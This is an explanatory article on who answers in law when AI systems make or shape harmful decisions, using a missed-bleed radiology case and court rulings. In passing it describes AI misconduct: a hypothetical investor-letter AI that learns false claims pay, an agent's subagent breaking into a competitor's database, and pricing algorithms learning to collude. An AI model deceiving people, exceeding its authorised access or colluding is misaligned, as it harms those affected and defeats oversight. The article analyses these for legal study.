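# Legal responsibility for decisions as AI approaches and exceeds human-level capability

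## What it means to answer in law for a decision

The law of responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) decisions concerns who must explain, pay or face punishment when a choice that an AI system made or shaped turns out badly. Courts mostly apply rules that judges and legislators developed for careless drivers, faulty goods and employees who make mistakes. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and armed forces now practise *delegation*, which means giving an AI system the task of choosing or acting, with or without human review afterwards.

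Under the older rules, a person has to answer for a decision, and in law that includes a company or a public body. An AI system does not count, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) found no legal system that treats one as a legal person. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, points out that nobody can sue or prosecute the system, so somebody else has to answer for it. While a human checks every choice, the checker is the obvious candidate, but seems a weaker one once the AI works faster than any human can follow or more accurately than any human can. The problem would be greatest with *superintelligence*, AI that generally outperforms humans at cognitive tasks.

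Some of the difficulty is technical. To build a modern system that can tell a bleed from a shadow on a brain scan, engineers train a model on a large number of scans, and the model learns patterns that no programmer wrote down. Such a system can pursue a goal with little human direction, and even its builders may be unable to explain why it produced a particular output, a feature lawyers call opacity.

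At the end of 2026, the strongest models do breakthrough-level work in mathematics, programming and science, but still sometimes fail at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when success meant answering all four variants correctly four times each. Individual people working with pen and paper got about 91% of the basic versions right. AI reaches human level at different times on different tasks, so a judge deciding whether a hospital should have trusted an AI to read brain scans needs to know how well it does that task, whatever its record in mathematics.

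### Four senses of "responsible"

Someone who calls a radiologist responsible for a missed bleed could mean several things. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished these meanings, and Porter and colleagues adapted his list for AI: causing an outcome, holding the duties of a role, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. For decisions that involve a machine, it helps to keep cause, blame and liability, and to add accountability, which scholars of government have analysed in detail.

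*Causing* an outcome is the least demanding sense of responsibility, since an actor only has to be one cause among others. Porter and colleagues prefer to test whether the act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. Courts usually start with a simpler question, whether the harm would have happened "but for" the conduct. The two tests give different results when two campers' fires merge and burn down a barn that either fire would have destroyed alone. Both campers count as causes under the first test, but neither does under the "but for" test. Storms, dogs and AI systems can all be causes, so causation alone is never enough for blame or liability.

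*Blame* requires more than causing harm. Philosophers usually also require that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what was at stake. If a running child knocks a waiter off balance and the waiter scalds a guest, the waiter caused the injury but is not to blame for it.

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or undergo punishment. It often follows blame, but the law can also impose it on someone who did nothing wrong, such as an employer or a manufacturer.

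*Accountability*, as Bovens describes it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to report and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing data is not enough, because it doesn't give any particular forum the right to question the actor. The consequences can come from outside the forum. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot enforce anything, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's report can.

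Today's AI fits this relationship badly. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) observes that in too many cases people cannot question an AI system or discuss its conduct with it, let alone sanction it. A chatbot will produce an explanation on request, but the Law Commission warns that the explanation may not be a reliable guide to how the output was produced. A person can at least give reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates answerability from blameworthiness, so that the person in charge first owes an answer and faces blame only if that answer neither justifies nor excuses the decision. A radiologist who points out that the same bright spot appeared on last year's scan has given the right kind of answer, even if the spot turns out to be fresh blood.

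### The basic terms of liability

A *legal person* is an entity that can hold rights and duties in law. A bakery company can own its oven, sue the supplier who sold it bad flour and owe money to a customer with food poisoning. The oven can do none of these things because it is not a legal person.

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. To win a negligence claim, the customer has to show that the shopkeeper owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that this kind of harm was reasonably foreseeable.

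How much care is reasonable depends on the *standard of care*, the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable person or professional in the same position. An electrician who rewires a kitchen has to work as a competent electrician would, even in their first week. American judges sometimes use the Hand formula, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably avert. For doctors, English courts use the *Bolam* test. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's guide for hospitals, says that a doctor meets this test if a responsible body of professional opinion, one that withstands logical analysis, supports what the doctor did. The firm expects the test to survive the arrival of AI. The test is based on the profession's practice, so what it requires can change as the profession's use of AI changes.

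*Strict liability* needs no proof that anyone was careless. If a new kettle's defective handle snaps and scalds the buyer, the manufacturer may owe compensation even though its factory ran every sensible check. It is less clear whether strict liability applies to AI. The British statute covers defective tangible goods, and according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), another law firm's briefing, it probably won't cover software on its own. A scanner with AI built in might be covered.

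*Vicarious liability* makes one person liable for a wrong that another committed. If a courier carelessly reverses into a garden wall on a delivery round, the courier company pays for the wall. An English judge held in 1834 that an employer is not liable for a driver who has gone off on "a frolic of his own". The rule also requires a wrongdoer, and an AI tool cannot be one because it is not a legal person. A hospital can therefore be vicariously liable for a radiologist who uses an AI tool carelessly, but not for the tool itself.

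Criminal law adds a further obstacle, because most offences require a state of mind. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI writes to investors and learns that false claims bring in more money, while no employee reads the letters. A prosecutor would have to show that the company knew the claims were false or unreasonably took a risk it was aware of. That may be hard if no employee knew, even though the investors have lost their money.

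### The parties and the missed bleed

A chain of delegation has four main positions. The *developer* builds or trains the AI system. The *deployer* puts it to use on real cases. The *professional user* works with its output, and the *person affected* bears the consequences of the decision.

In practice "the developer" may be half a dozen firms. In the Law Commission's example of a diagnostic system, a hospital hires a contractor, the contractor adapts a general model obtained from someone else, a data company prepares the training examples, and a software company builds the program around the model. The hospital treats the patients and can switch the system off at any moment, but it had little say in the design. The data company will never meet a patient, although it shaped the system heavily.

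Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with signs of a stroke. The drug t-PA can dissolve a clot that is blocking a blood vessel, but it makes bleeding worse, so a doctor first orders a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The hospital's AI reads the scan. A radiologist also looks at it and signs a report that finds no bleeding. The emergency doctor relies on the report and gives t-PA. The patient does have a bleed, which spreads and causes permanent brain damage.

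This is close to the case in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), where the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed (the *overruled alert*). In a variant, the *shared miss*, the AI reports a clear scan and the radiologist agrees. The patient's injury is the same in both cases, but what the parties could have known differs.

| Party | What the party did | What the party could have known |
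|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained and tested the AI, chose how suspicious a scan must look before it triggers an alert, wrote the instructions | How often the AI missed bleeds in testing, and on what kinds of scan; nothing about this patient |
| Hospital (deployer) | Bought the AI, decided when radiologists see its output, trained them, set their workload | The developer's test results, the AI's record on the hospital's own patients if anyone kept one, the time radiologists spend per scan |
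| Radiologist (professional user) | Examined the scan, saw the AI's output, signed the report | The scan and the patient's history, plus the AI's weak spots if the hospital had explained them; rarely why the AI reached its result |
| Patient (person affected) | Underwent the scan and the treatment | Next to nothing, perhaps not even that an AI took part |

The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that courts have decided few cases about harm from AI. English lawyers therefore rely on a non-binding text from July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Under that text, the middle two rows of the table matter most for hospitals. On Clyde & Co's reading, a clinician who does not understand the tool or properly supervise its output risks a finding of negligence. An NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, also owes patients its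 own duty of care, which it cannot pass to anyone else, so blaming a defective tool is unlikely to spare it from liability.

The developer's liability depends largely on foreseeability, but the developer may not escape liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted this failure on this scan. The Law Commission considers that argument in the case of a household robot that injures an infant after passing an enormous number of safety tests. Under English negligence law, even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that anyone foresaw the exact mechanism. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that opacity results from developers' own design choices, often made to gain accuracy, and that courts should therefore relax the foreseeability requirement where it usually defeats injured people's claims. Even a developer who foresaw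 the risk has not been negligent if they took every reasonable precaution, and the same may be true of the hospital and the radiologist. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine's decision caused harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

People's judgements of the radiologist also depend on matters that the radiologist may not control. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 people read one of two versions of the overruled alert, with the same bleed, alert and wrong conclusion in each. When the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist looked once before seeing the alert and again after it, about 53% thought so. Reading a scenario is very different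 from hearing expert witnesses at a trial, but a gap of more than twenty points is large, and a hospital may set the order of reading for its whole department. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports on an earlier experiment with more than 1,300 participants. One of the researchers warned that AI could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the same finding with no AI involved.

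### Three degrees of delegation

In the missed-bleed case, the AI *advises*. Its output goes to the radiologist, and the emergency doctor receives no report until the radiologist signs one.

The hospital could set up the same software differently. If the software sends the AI's report to the emergency doctor after five minutes unless the radiologist holds it back, the AI *acts unless stopped*. If it sends every report immediately and the radiologists only audit a sample at the end of the month, the AI *acts alone*. The simplest way to tell the three arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the human does nothing. A radiologist who is called away to another patient delays the treatment under the original arrangement, approves it by default under the second, and has no effect on it under the third.

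Real systems fall between these points. The Law Commission puts a scan that a specialist reviews near one end and a customer-service chatbot near the other. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes British policymakers preparing for firms to move along this range, from AI that assists a decision to systems that decide and act under human oversight.

An AI system can act alone even in routine administration. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Farrar (2026) points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that nobody at City Hall had written code instructing it to say so. The city had chosen to offer the service, but no official chose that answer or had the chance to stop it. Decisions are even harder to trace when they pass through a longer chain of AI agents. Jordi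 Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes to Farrar an agent that splits one person's task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who, or what, decided which part.

The degree of delegation can differ from one decision to another, even within a single product. A hospital may use an AI only to advise on diagnosis, but let the same AI set the order in which radiologists read scans. If the AI ranks a bleeding patient fortieth, the radiologist who reads the scan two hours later has full authority over the report but had none over the delay.

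## Whose decision it is when an AI makes it

Before a court can decide whether anyone is liable, it has to settle whether there was a decision and, if so, whose it was. Lawyers call this step *attribution*. With a human decision-maker, it is so easy that judges rarely mention it. If a radiologist signs a report, the report is the radiologist's. Attribution is harder when a hospital's software puts a bleeding patient fortieth in the queue and no person chose that place. Courts in Australia, the European Union, Singapore, Canada and Germany have dealt with versions of this problem but have not settled on one test.

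### Whether there was a decision

In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. An officer discussed the debt with Pintarich and keyed some details into a computer template. The system then produced and posted a form letter that the officer never read. In it the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a figure that supposedly included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and it eventually waived only a small part of the interest. He had paid about $318,000 less than he originally owed.

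Like Pintarich, all three appeal judges read the letter as an agreement to settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against him because they found that no decision had been made. In their view, a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had never made up his mind about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the power to waive so much, and nobody else had considered the request.

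The third judge, Kerr, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter and signs it without checking, missing a mistake. That person would not be allowed to disown the letter. Kerr added that Australian agencies already used automated systems for bulk decisions, so the usual picture of a human mind reaching a conclusion first "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He doubted his colleagues' view that such mix-ups would probably be rare. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, so the majority's ruling stood (The Tax Institute, 2018).

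The tax office's system only filled in templates and was far from AI, but the majority's test matters more for software that does its own weighing. If a decision needs a human mental process, an agency that lets software grant and refuse applications on its own makes no decisions, unless a statute treats the software's output as a decision. Australia's law on business names, for example, treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. Without such a clause, people may be unable to hold the agency to a computer's promise, and may have no decision to challenge if the computer refuses their application. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, took the case as a reason to ask whether the traditional doctrines still suit their purpose. However, the majority accepted that its test might not fit every issue. It also did not decide whether the letter was a binding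 contract or a promise that the office could not go back on, because Pintarich raised those arguments too late.

The EU Court of Justice came close to the opposite result in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores and sells them to lenders. A lender turned down a loan applicant, who then asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. EU data protection law gives people special rights against decisions based solely on automated processing, but SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

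The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would owe the applicant an explanation it didn't have, and SCHUFA, which did have it, wouldn't be required to give it.

In the SCHUFA case, the EU judges treated the score that settled the matter as the decision, even though a person formally had the last word. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital AI whose "no bleed" result doctors almost never question. The ruling gives the applicant someone to question, but it does not make SCHUFA pay for a lost loan. The court also did not quantify how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the ruling to apply, so it isn't obvious what should happen to a bank that departs from the score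 in one case out of five.

### Whose knowledge counts

The question has been easier in contract law, because courts accepted long ago that people can make contracts through machines without knowing it. The owner of a ticket machine in a car park makes an offer to every driver who puts in a coin. In 2007 an English judge held that policies issued by software bound an insurer even while nobody at the insurer knew about them. But some rules of contract law depend on what a party knew when the contract was made, which is harder to determine when its program made the contract.

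That question decided the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices and left the market nearly empty. The exchange's software flagged two customers who had traded with borrowed money as possibly unable to repay, and automatically bought the currency ether for them at the best price on offer. That offer came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when its software had too few market prices to work with. The going rate was about 0.04, so B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.

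Quoine reversed the trades the next day and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied on the law of mistake, under which a party may be unable to enforce a deal if it knew the other side was mistaken about the terms. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades as they happened.

The majority looked instead at the programmer's state of mind, from the time of programming up to the contract. It asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he had meant to take advantage. The trial judge had found that he had not. Boonen mainly wanted to protect the firm if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price unlikely. The majority also thought that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades, and upheld the contracts.

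Low and Mik had already criticised this approach in its earlier form. They argued that if nobody's knowledge counts, anyone who trades by algorithm is immune from the law of mistake, but that treating a past programmer as knowing about a future mistake requires the programmer to predict the future. The judges replied that a programmer need only have foreseen the *type* of mistake. They also counted anything the programmer or the person running the program learned later, so someone who notices that a program is profiting from other people's errors and leaves it running cannot plead that they wrote it innocently.

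One judge, Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a human trader would have thought on seeing the trades. The message B2C2 sent Quoine after inspecting the printouts the next morning was good evidence of this. It began "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought a court should be able to undo such a bargain if no third party had yet relied on it.

The majority's method suits the software in the case, which was deterministic. Since the same input always produced the same output, a court could work back from the price to the programmer's reasons. With a system that learns, the developer may have set only a goal, such as profit, and the system may have learned by itself that waiting for other people's blunders is profitable. A court using the majority's method may then find that the programmer knew nothing about the price. Mance's test works better for such a system because it doesn't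 depend on anyone having foreseen anything. But under that test, a trader could not be sure that an odd-looking deal would stand until a human on each side had seen it.

### Whose words they are

Courts have been quicker to attribute a machine's output to the company behind it when that output is a statement to the public. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required customers to ask before the flight. According to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis for legislators, the airline argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

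In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt against Air Canada. It rejected what it described as the airline's claim that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and ordered it to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The ruling doesn't bind any other court, but it is influential because it is hard to think of a good argument for the other side.

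A regional court in Munich has since reached a similar result against a much larger company, Google. On 28 May 2026, it granted an interim injunction over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for a certain publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary opened with "yes". It then described subscription traps and unexpected bills for services such as company listings, sent after phone calls that had never taken place. It also linked the publisher to dubious firms with which it had no connection. The first source cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

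*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law treats a search engine as an indirect contributor to ordinary search results, liable only once someone has told it about an obvious violation. But the Munich judges treated Google as the direct source of the AI summary. The AI had put its findings in its own words and order, and some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had to accept the results as its own because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms.

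Google objected that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the summary to a newspaper headline. If a headline makes sense on its own, the publisher is responsible for it, even though a reader could find the truth on an inside page. The judges also refused Google the leniency that search engines get. Courts had granted it because nobody could use the internet without search engines and because a search engine cannot check every page it lists. People can manage without AI summaries, and Google can compare a summary with the pages it draws on.

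Part of the reasoning resembles the SCHUFA ruling. The publisher could not sue the linked websites over claims they had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, some victims would have nobody to sue.

This ruling supports only limited conclusions, because it is a first-instance decision in interim proceedings and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The publisher had also complained to Google in February, and Google still hadn't compared the summary with its sources, so the court might have issued the same order under a rule that required notice first. One injunction is not enough to support Vetrugno's conclusion that any company which puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system produces, but he can also cite related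 rulings from courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

In the United States, companies have also made the opposite argument, claiming AI output as speech because the constitution protects speech. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against the maker of a chatbot. In 2025 the Florida judge declined to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds and questioned whether output can be expressive when no human has made an expressive choice. The company lost its argument because the judge was not yet ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech, while the company in the Munich case lost its defence because the judges attributed a summary to it.

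### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has written the result in the Air Canada case into statute. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Under the ban, a claimant still has to prove every element of the case, and defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the missed bleed had happened in Los Angeles, the hospital could not defend itself by arguing that the AI misread the scan on its own. It could still argue that the patient would have suffered the same damage without the drug, that no competent hospital could have foreseen this kind of error, or that the developer had hidden poor test results.

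Legislators barred the argument before any defendant had won with it, as far as the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew. Two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read an earlier version of the bill as a ban on any evidence about how an AI had behaved. The final text addresses this concern by listing the defences that remain available.

The line between the barred defence and the surviving ones may still be hard to draw. A developer might argue that its system developed a harmful behaviour after release that no engineer could have foreseen. This could be treated as a claim that the AI acted autonomously, which the statute forbids, or as evidence about foreseeability, which it allows. A careful lawyer will present it as evidence about foreseeability. The statute therefore stops a company from blaming the AI as if it were another defendant,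 but a court could still find that nobody was at fault.

### The responsibility gap argument

Some philosophers think that learning systems unavoidably create the possibility that no one is responsible for a decision. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and argued that none of them could fairly be blamed. Since he thought that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each killing, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

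The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if they controlled it or could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee the particular acts of a system that learns.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. So when such an act does harm, nobody is responsible.

Liability plainly doesn't require control or foresight. An employer pays for a courier's careless driving without having controlled the van, and the Munich injunction against Google did not depend on the company being at fault. It is more plausible that blame requires control or foresight, but it matters what the person has to foresee. A drunk driver has lost control of the car by the time of the crash and could not have known which cyclist they would hit. People still blame the driver, because anyone can foresee that kind of accident before getting into the car.

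The maker or operator of a learning system can foresee the kinds of error it will make and how often, even without being able to predict single outputs. Matthias, quoted by Mukherjee and Chang, argued that the maker or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour", which is a fair description of single outputs. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier reports tests from early 2026 that found mistakes in Google's AI summaries about 10% of the time. He also describes a pending lawsuit by a Canadian fiddler whom a summary had falsely labelled a sex offender. With an error rate like that and trillions of searches a year, Google can be confident that its software will defame someone else, though it cannot know whom.

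Some acts that look like a machine's own result from human decisions. In October 2023 a driverless car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. As Mukherjee and Chang recount, the car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the type of collision and carried out a standard manoeuvre, pulling over. Engineers had programmed that manoeuvre in advance without providing properly for a person under the car, and people could have asked beforehand what the car would do in that situation.

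The premise that nobody could have foreseen an AI's decision is more plausible when the system behaves in a new way. In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being programmed to collude. The first company whose software did this could honestly have claimed to be surprised. A company that installs similar software now will find that claim harder to make, because the result has been published. Such gaps in responsibility shrink as people learn how AI behaves, but new systems open them again.

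Under present law, an AI cannot be responsible for a decision because it is not a legal person, though some scholars want to change that. Sparrow argued instead that a machine cannot be responsible because it cannot be punished, since punishing something requires being able to make it suffer.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the premises concern the harmful act and people also answer for the earlier choice to delegate. Somebody decided which cases to give the system and how much to test and supervise it. Schneier argues on these lines that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their errors. If it could avoid that liability by using AI, it would have a strong reason to replace its writers whether or not the AI was any good.

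This reply covers most real cases, including every case where someone deployed a system carelessly. The difficult cases are those where delegating was the right choice. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss 50 of every 1,000 bleeds and an AI misses 20. The hospital tests the AI properly, monitors it and has it read the scans instead. This serves patients better, but the AI still misses 20 of every 1,000 bleeds, and nobody is to blame for those misses.

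Whether this is a responsibility gap depends on how one thinks of the AI's output. A few patients die under anaesthetic even when the whole team does everything right, and people call that bad luck. If a missed bleed is the same sort of thing, it comes from a risk that was worth taking, and there is no gap. A defender of the argument will answer that a scan report is a judgement about one patient, and that a patient harmed by a wrong judgement should have someone to ask about it. On that view, the gap is real even though the AI has prevented 30 injuries. Both sides can accept all the facts about AI, so those facts will not settle the disagreement.

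The other common reply is that compensation does not require blame. Mukherjee and Chang's companion article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), proposes strict liability or no-fault schemes for harms in which nobody can separate the human contribution from the machine's. Under such a scheme, the 20 patients would not have to find a culprit to get their money, which is probably what matters most to most injured people.

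But the reply only works where such rules exist, and Mukherjee and Chang note that American courts often refuse to treat software as a product. Injured people then have to prove negligence, which includes showing that the harm was foreseeable. Compensation also doesn't resolve Sparrow's example, because paying the families of soldiers who were killed after surrendering doesn't settle who deserves blame for their deaths.

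### Crimes that need a guilty mind

The gap is widest in criminal law because most offences require a guilty mind (intent, knowledge or recklessness). Companies can commit crimes, but courts generally establish a company's guilty mind by attributing an employee's state of mind to it. Suppose someone asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several smaller agents, one of which breaks into a competitor's database. American law punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". The software accessed the database but has no intent in the legal sense, and the user only wanted a report. The Law Commission's example of the company whose AI learned to mislead investors raises the same problem.

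Many AI crimes fall outside the gap. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, a person who tells an AI agent to steal passwords is guilty in the same way as someone who sends an unsuspecting child to fetch a stolen wallet. A person who knows that an AI agent is likely to break the law and runs it anyway may be reckless. Avoiding finding out is not always a defence. In *Quoine*, a civil case, the Singapore Court of Appeal repeated that shutting one's eyes to the obvious counts as actual knowledge, and criminal courts use much the same idea. The gap consists of harm that nobody wanted or knowingly risked.

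When a human is supervising the machine, prosecutors can look for a guilty mind in that person. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Mukherjee and Chang treat the case as an example of the nearest human being held liable regardless of how much control that person had. The case fits imperfectly, because federal investigators had concluded that the driver's distraction was the probable cause of the crash. A car like Cruise's has no safety driver, so a prosecutor would have to find a guilty mind among the people who designed and ran it.

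Punishing someone for a single accident that nobody intended or knowingly risked seems unjust. But if the criminal law never punishes such harms, a company can arrange its work so that no employee ever knows enough to be guilty. Legislators could respond with offences that require only negligence, or with a duty to prevent certain harms. Britain already punishes companies that fail to prevent bribery, but that offence still requires somebody to commit the bribery. A version for AI would have to apply even when no human had done wrong.

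### Finding human fault in the design of the machine

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to narrow the gap without new offences and without treating AI as a person. They call it *operational agency*. A court would examine how the AI system works and use what it finds as evidence about the people behind it. Three features matter:

| Feature of the AI system | What it stands in for | Question in the missed-bleed case |
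|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: what the system works towards | Intent | Did the developer reward the AI for fast, uncluttered reports at the expense of catching bleeds? |
| Predictive processing: what the system anticipates | Foresight | Did the AI register a real chance of a bleed and still report a clear scan? |
| Safety architecture: what limits and checks the system has | Standard of care | Did uncertain scans go to a radiologist, or did the AI report them like any others? |

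The court would then draw a graph of who influenced what, covering the developer, any firm that adapted the model, the deployer, the user and the AI systems themselves, and divide responsibility accordingly. The two scholars call this a "permeable" legal fiction because a court looks past the AI to the humans involved. They contrast it with making the AI a legal person, which could shield those humans from responsibility.

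The proposal is strongest for negligence. Engineers chose the system's safeguards, and there is a record of them that a court can compare with what a careful firm would have built. This kind of inquiry would have suited the Cruise accident well.

A system's goals are good evidence of what its developer intended only if training gave the system the goals the developer wanted, and with learning systems that is often in doubt. If an AI deceives investors, its developers may have wanted it to, which is close to fraud, or they may equally have rewarded sales without thinking about how the AI would make them, which looks more like carelessness. Foresight raises a similar problem, because a warning in the system's records proves little about what any employee knew unless someone read it. In a civil case, where the claimant needs only to show what is more likely than not, evidence about the system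 could be decisive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove a person's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and such evidence will rarely be enough without emails, test reports or witnesses to show what the people involved knew.

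## Who pays when the decision does harm

A patient who sues over a missed bleed usually wants money, and can win it without proving a guilty mind. A court can leave the cost of the injury with the patient or move it to the developer, the hospital or the radiologist. If it moves the cost, it may do so under negligence, strict product liability, vicarious liability or a *non-delegable duty*, which is a duty whose holder stays liable even after handing the task to someone else. The choice of rule also affects how much each party spends on safety and whether anyone uses the AI.

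### How much care is enough

To apply the rule of negligence, courts need some way of telling how much care is enough. The Hand formula comes from an American case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

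B < P × L

Few precautions eliminate a risk, so P is best read as how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Juries don't do this calculation, but according to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, they weigh much the same things: how likely and severe the foreseeable harm was, and what the defendant could have done about it.

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI on 100,000 cases a year. The AI causes 100 injuries that cost $200,000 each, or $20m in total. The developer could prevent 40% of the injuries by spending $3m a year. The hospitals could add a check, for $1m a year, that prevents 10% of whatever injuries remain.

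The developer's improvement costs $30 per case. It lowers the chance of injury from 0.1% to 0.06%, which is worth $80 per case, so the developer is negligent if it doesn't make the improvement. The hospitals' check costs $10 per case and lowers the chance from 0.06% to 0.054%, which is worth $12. The hospitals are therefore also negligent if they skip the check, though its benefit barely exceeds its cost. With both precautions in place, the AI still causes 54 injuries a year, costing $10.8m. If no other precaution is worth its price, nobody has been negligent.

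One party's duty can depend on what the other has done. If the hospitals' check cost $1.5m, they would have to pay for it with the unimproved AI, where it prevents $2m of harm, but not with the improved one, where it prevents only $1.2m. A court judging the hospitals therefore needs to know how good the developer's AI was.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed a different test, which puts liability on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In the example, the developer spends about 38 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents, and the hospitals spend 83 cents. This favours making the developer liable, but the hospitals should still bear some liability because their check also costs less than the harm it prevents.

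### Who bears the remaining $10.8m

The table shows who bears the cost of the precautions and the 54 injuries if both precautions are in place and the courts get the facts right. The radiologist has no column because a hospital normally pays for its employees' carelessness.

| Rule | Developer | Hospitals | Injured patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $3m | $1m | $10.8m |
| Strict product liability, if a defect caused every remaining injury | $13.8m | $1m | $0 |
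| Vicarious liability, if no employee was careless | $3m | $1m | $10.8m |
| Non-delegable duty, if it covers every remaining injury | $3m | $11.8m | $0 |

The total is $14.8m in every row. The rule determines who pays first, and the parties may then shift the cost to each other. For instance, a developer that has to pay $10.8m will raise its price or write a contract that makes the hospitals reimburse it.

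If only the developer were liable, the hospitals would have no reason to run their own check, since the developer would pay for the injuries. The developer could offer them a discount of up to $1.2m to run it. In practice, the hospitals usually remain liable for negligence too, so they have to run it anyway.

Vicarious liability does not help the patients in the example because it requires a person who did wrong. Some scholars would change this. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) suggests that American courts could plausibly extend the rule to AI agents acting on behalf of designers or users, and *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* treats the idea at length. If courts treated the AI like an employee, the hospitals would pay for any error that would have been careless in a human, but not for errors that a careful human would also have made.

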